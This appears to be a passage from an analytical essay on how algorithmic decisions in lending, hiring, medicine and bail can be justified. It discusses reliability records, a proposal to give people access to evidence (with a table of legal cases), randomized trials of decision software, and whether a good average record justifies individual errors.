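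The philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue, as Buijsman reports, that doctors can be justified in trusting software they don't understand if it comes from a reliable process. Durán's account of reliability includes test scores, how people built and maintain the software, and whether it fits with expert knowledge. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates criminality from photographs of faces, which would fail this standard however well it did on a test. Another philosopher, A. J. London, warns that preferring explainable medical software could harm patients if that software is less accurate and misses more disease.

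These are good arguments for software with a measurable record. But a record can mislead if it leaves out refused borrowers, or if it includes coma patients who died because doctors acted on the prediction. The broader definition of reliability helps a little, since doctors can also consider what is known about brain injury, but it doesn't help an employer that hasn't decided what makes a candidate the best.

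### Letting people test the system

A loan applicant who is told she was rejected because her debts were too high may understand the decision and still be unable to challenge it. She doesn't know whether the lender calculated her debts correctly or accepted other people with the same debts. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that she needs access to evidence, such as the data the lender used or its decisions about similar applicants.

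Stewart collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people challenged decisions involving algorithms. The cases came from searches of legal databases, regulators' published actions, and lists kept by academics, journalists and campaigners. A case counted as a success if it led to a judgment for the plaintiff, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still open | Success rate in finished cases |
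|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

All six failures with full access were cases against online platforms. Stewart attributes them to Section 230, an American law that protects platforms from liability for much of what their users post. Of the other 103 finished cases with any access, 101 succeeded. However, the Supreme Court decided one of the six, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, without applying Section 230. The Court also ruled before the plaintiffs reached the stage of obtaining evidence from the company, so it is doubtful that they had full access.

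The open cases could change the success rates considerably. If every open case without access succeeded and every open case with access failed, the rates would be 64% without access and 72% with it. Cases with access would still have the higher rate, but this would not show that access caused the difference.

Stewart says the gap probably reflects which cases reach court and how they proceed. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and people may drop a case if the evidence shows no wrongdoing. Judges may also be more willing to grant access when a claim looks strong.

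The way Stewart selected and classified the cases adds to the problem. The regulatory actions in the sample were consent decrees, formal findings and settlements above $50,000, nearly all of which would count as successes by definition. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. Plaintiffs with better cases were therefore more likely to be in the "partial" row. The one success without access is also misleading, because public and political pressure led California to abandon a fraud system that had locked people out of benefits.

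The argument for access doesn't depend on these numbers, because Stewart also defends it as a matter of fairness. Under the proposal, anyone who receives an unfavourable decision could submit up to 50 altered versions of their details and see how the result changes. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference.

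Testing whether irrelevant information changes the software's decision would work even where nobody agrees on who the best candidate is. But it can't show whether the applicant would have done the job well. People are also unlikely to contest errors in their favour, so the testing would do little to reveal loans that a bank should have refused. A company could make its software behave better during tests than in real decisions, and Stewart suggests unannounced audits to prevent this.

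European law already provides part of this. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case from Austria, C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company may be able to meet this requirement by telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result, but not by just handing over a complex formula. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Under Stewart's proposal, the customer would choose which changes to test, whereas a company giving an explanation can choose the ones that make it look fair.

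### Testing the policy

When a hospital or court introduces prediction software, its staff make decisions differently. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* therefore argues that researchers should study what happens to people as a result, not just how accurate the predictions are. The most credible way to study this is to randomize use of the software and compare outcomes, as in the trials of bail risk scores.

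Such trials can reveal failures that an accuracy test would miss. In one large pilot, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers access to software that suggested programmes for jobseekers, but the caseworkers largely ignored it. But in a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. That is a good reason to keep the programme, but it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed, since extra advice might also have helped students chosen in a simpler way.

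According to the paper, randomized trials are often impractical when the stakes are high. Researchers can instead compare results before and after a change, although other things may have changed at the same time. After Kentucky required judges to take more account of risk scores, judges released more defendants without requiring money bail. White defendants with low or moderate scores benefited more than Black defendants with similar scores. Checking the scores against rearrests would not have revealed this difference, because it arose from how judges used the scores.

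People may also disagree about which outcomes matter most, as they do in the bail trials. Researchers can report several outcomes, but deciding which matter most is a political choice. Trials can also test alternatives to better prediction. The paper cites research on unemployment which found that when help is very scarce, providing more of it usually does more good than choosing better who gets it.

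### An average record and one person

Suppose a lender has tested its policy well and knows, from loans made at random, that 20% of the people it refuses would have repaid. If it refuses 1,000 people, about 200 of those refusals are mistakes, and nobody can tell which ones. The five approaches differ most on whether the lender's good average record justifies its decision about any one of those people.

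Buijsman links the case for relying on a good record to an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. A criminal trial sometimes convicts an innocent person, but a verdict can still be justified if the procedure produces the correct verdict often enough and the court followed it. On this view, the lender's policy justifies all 1,000 refusals, including the 200 mistakes.

But a criminal trial also lets the defendant hear the evidence and respond to it. Buijsman cites the legal philosophers Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie, who argue that people are owed this opportunity even when it isn't needed to reach the right result. Stewart argues for access on similar grounds. Robbins would want the lender to have reasons that a person could examine and defend, and a low default rate does not provide them.

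Wang and colleagues argue that how much justification a decision needs also depends on what is at stake and whether the person has other options. This seems right, since someone refused a loan can often try another lender, while a defendant cannot choose another court. A good average record is therefore a better justification for refusing a loan than for detaining someone, even if the two systems make mistakes equally often.

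The disagreement matters in practice when appeals make the results worse. Suppose the lender allows appeals and its officers reverse 100 of the 1,000 refusals. If 25 of those applicants repay and 75 default, the appeals have corrected 25 mistakes and created 75 new ones. Someone who judges a procedure only by its results would abolish the appeals, while someone who thinks each applicant is owed a hearing could keep them despite the extra defaults.
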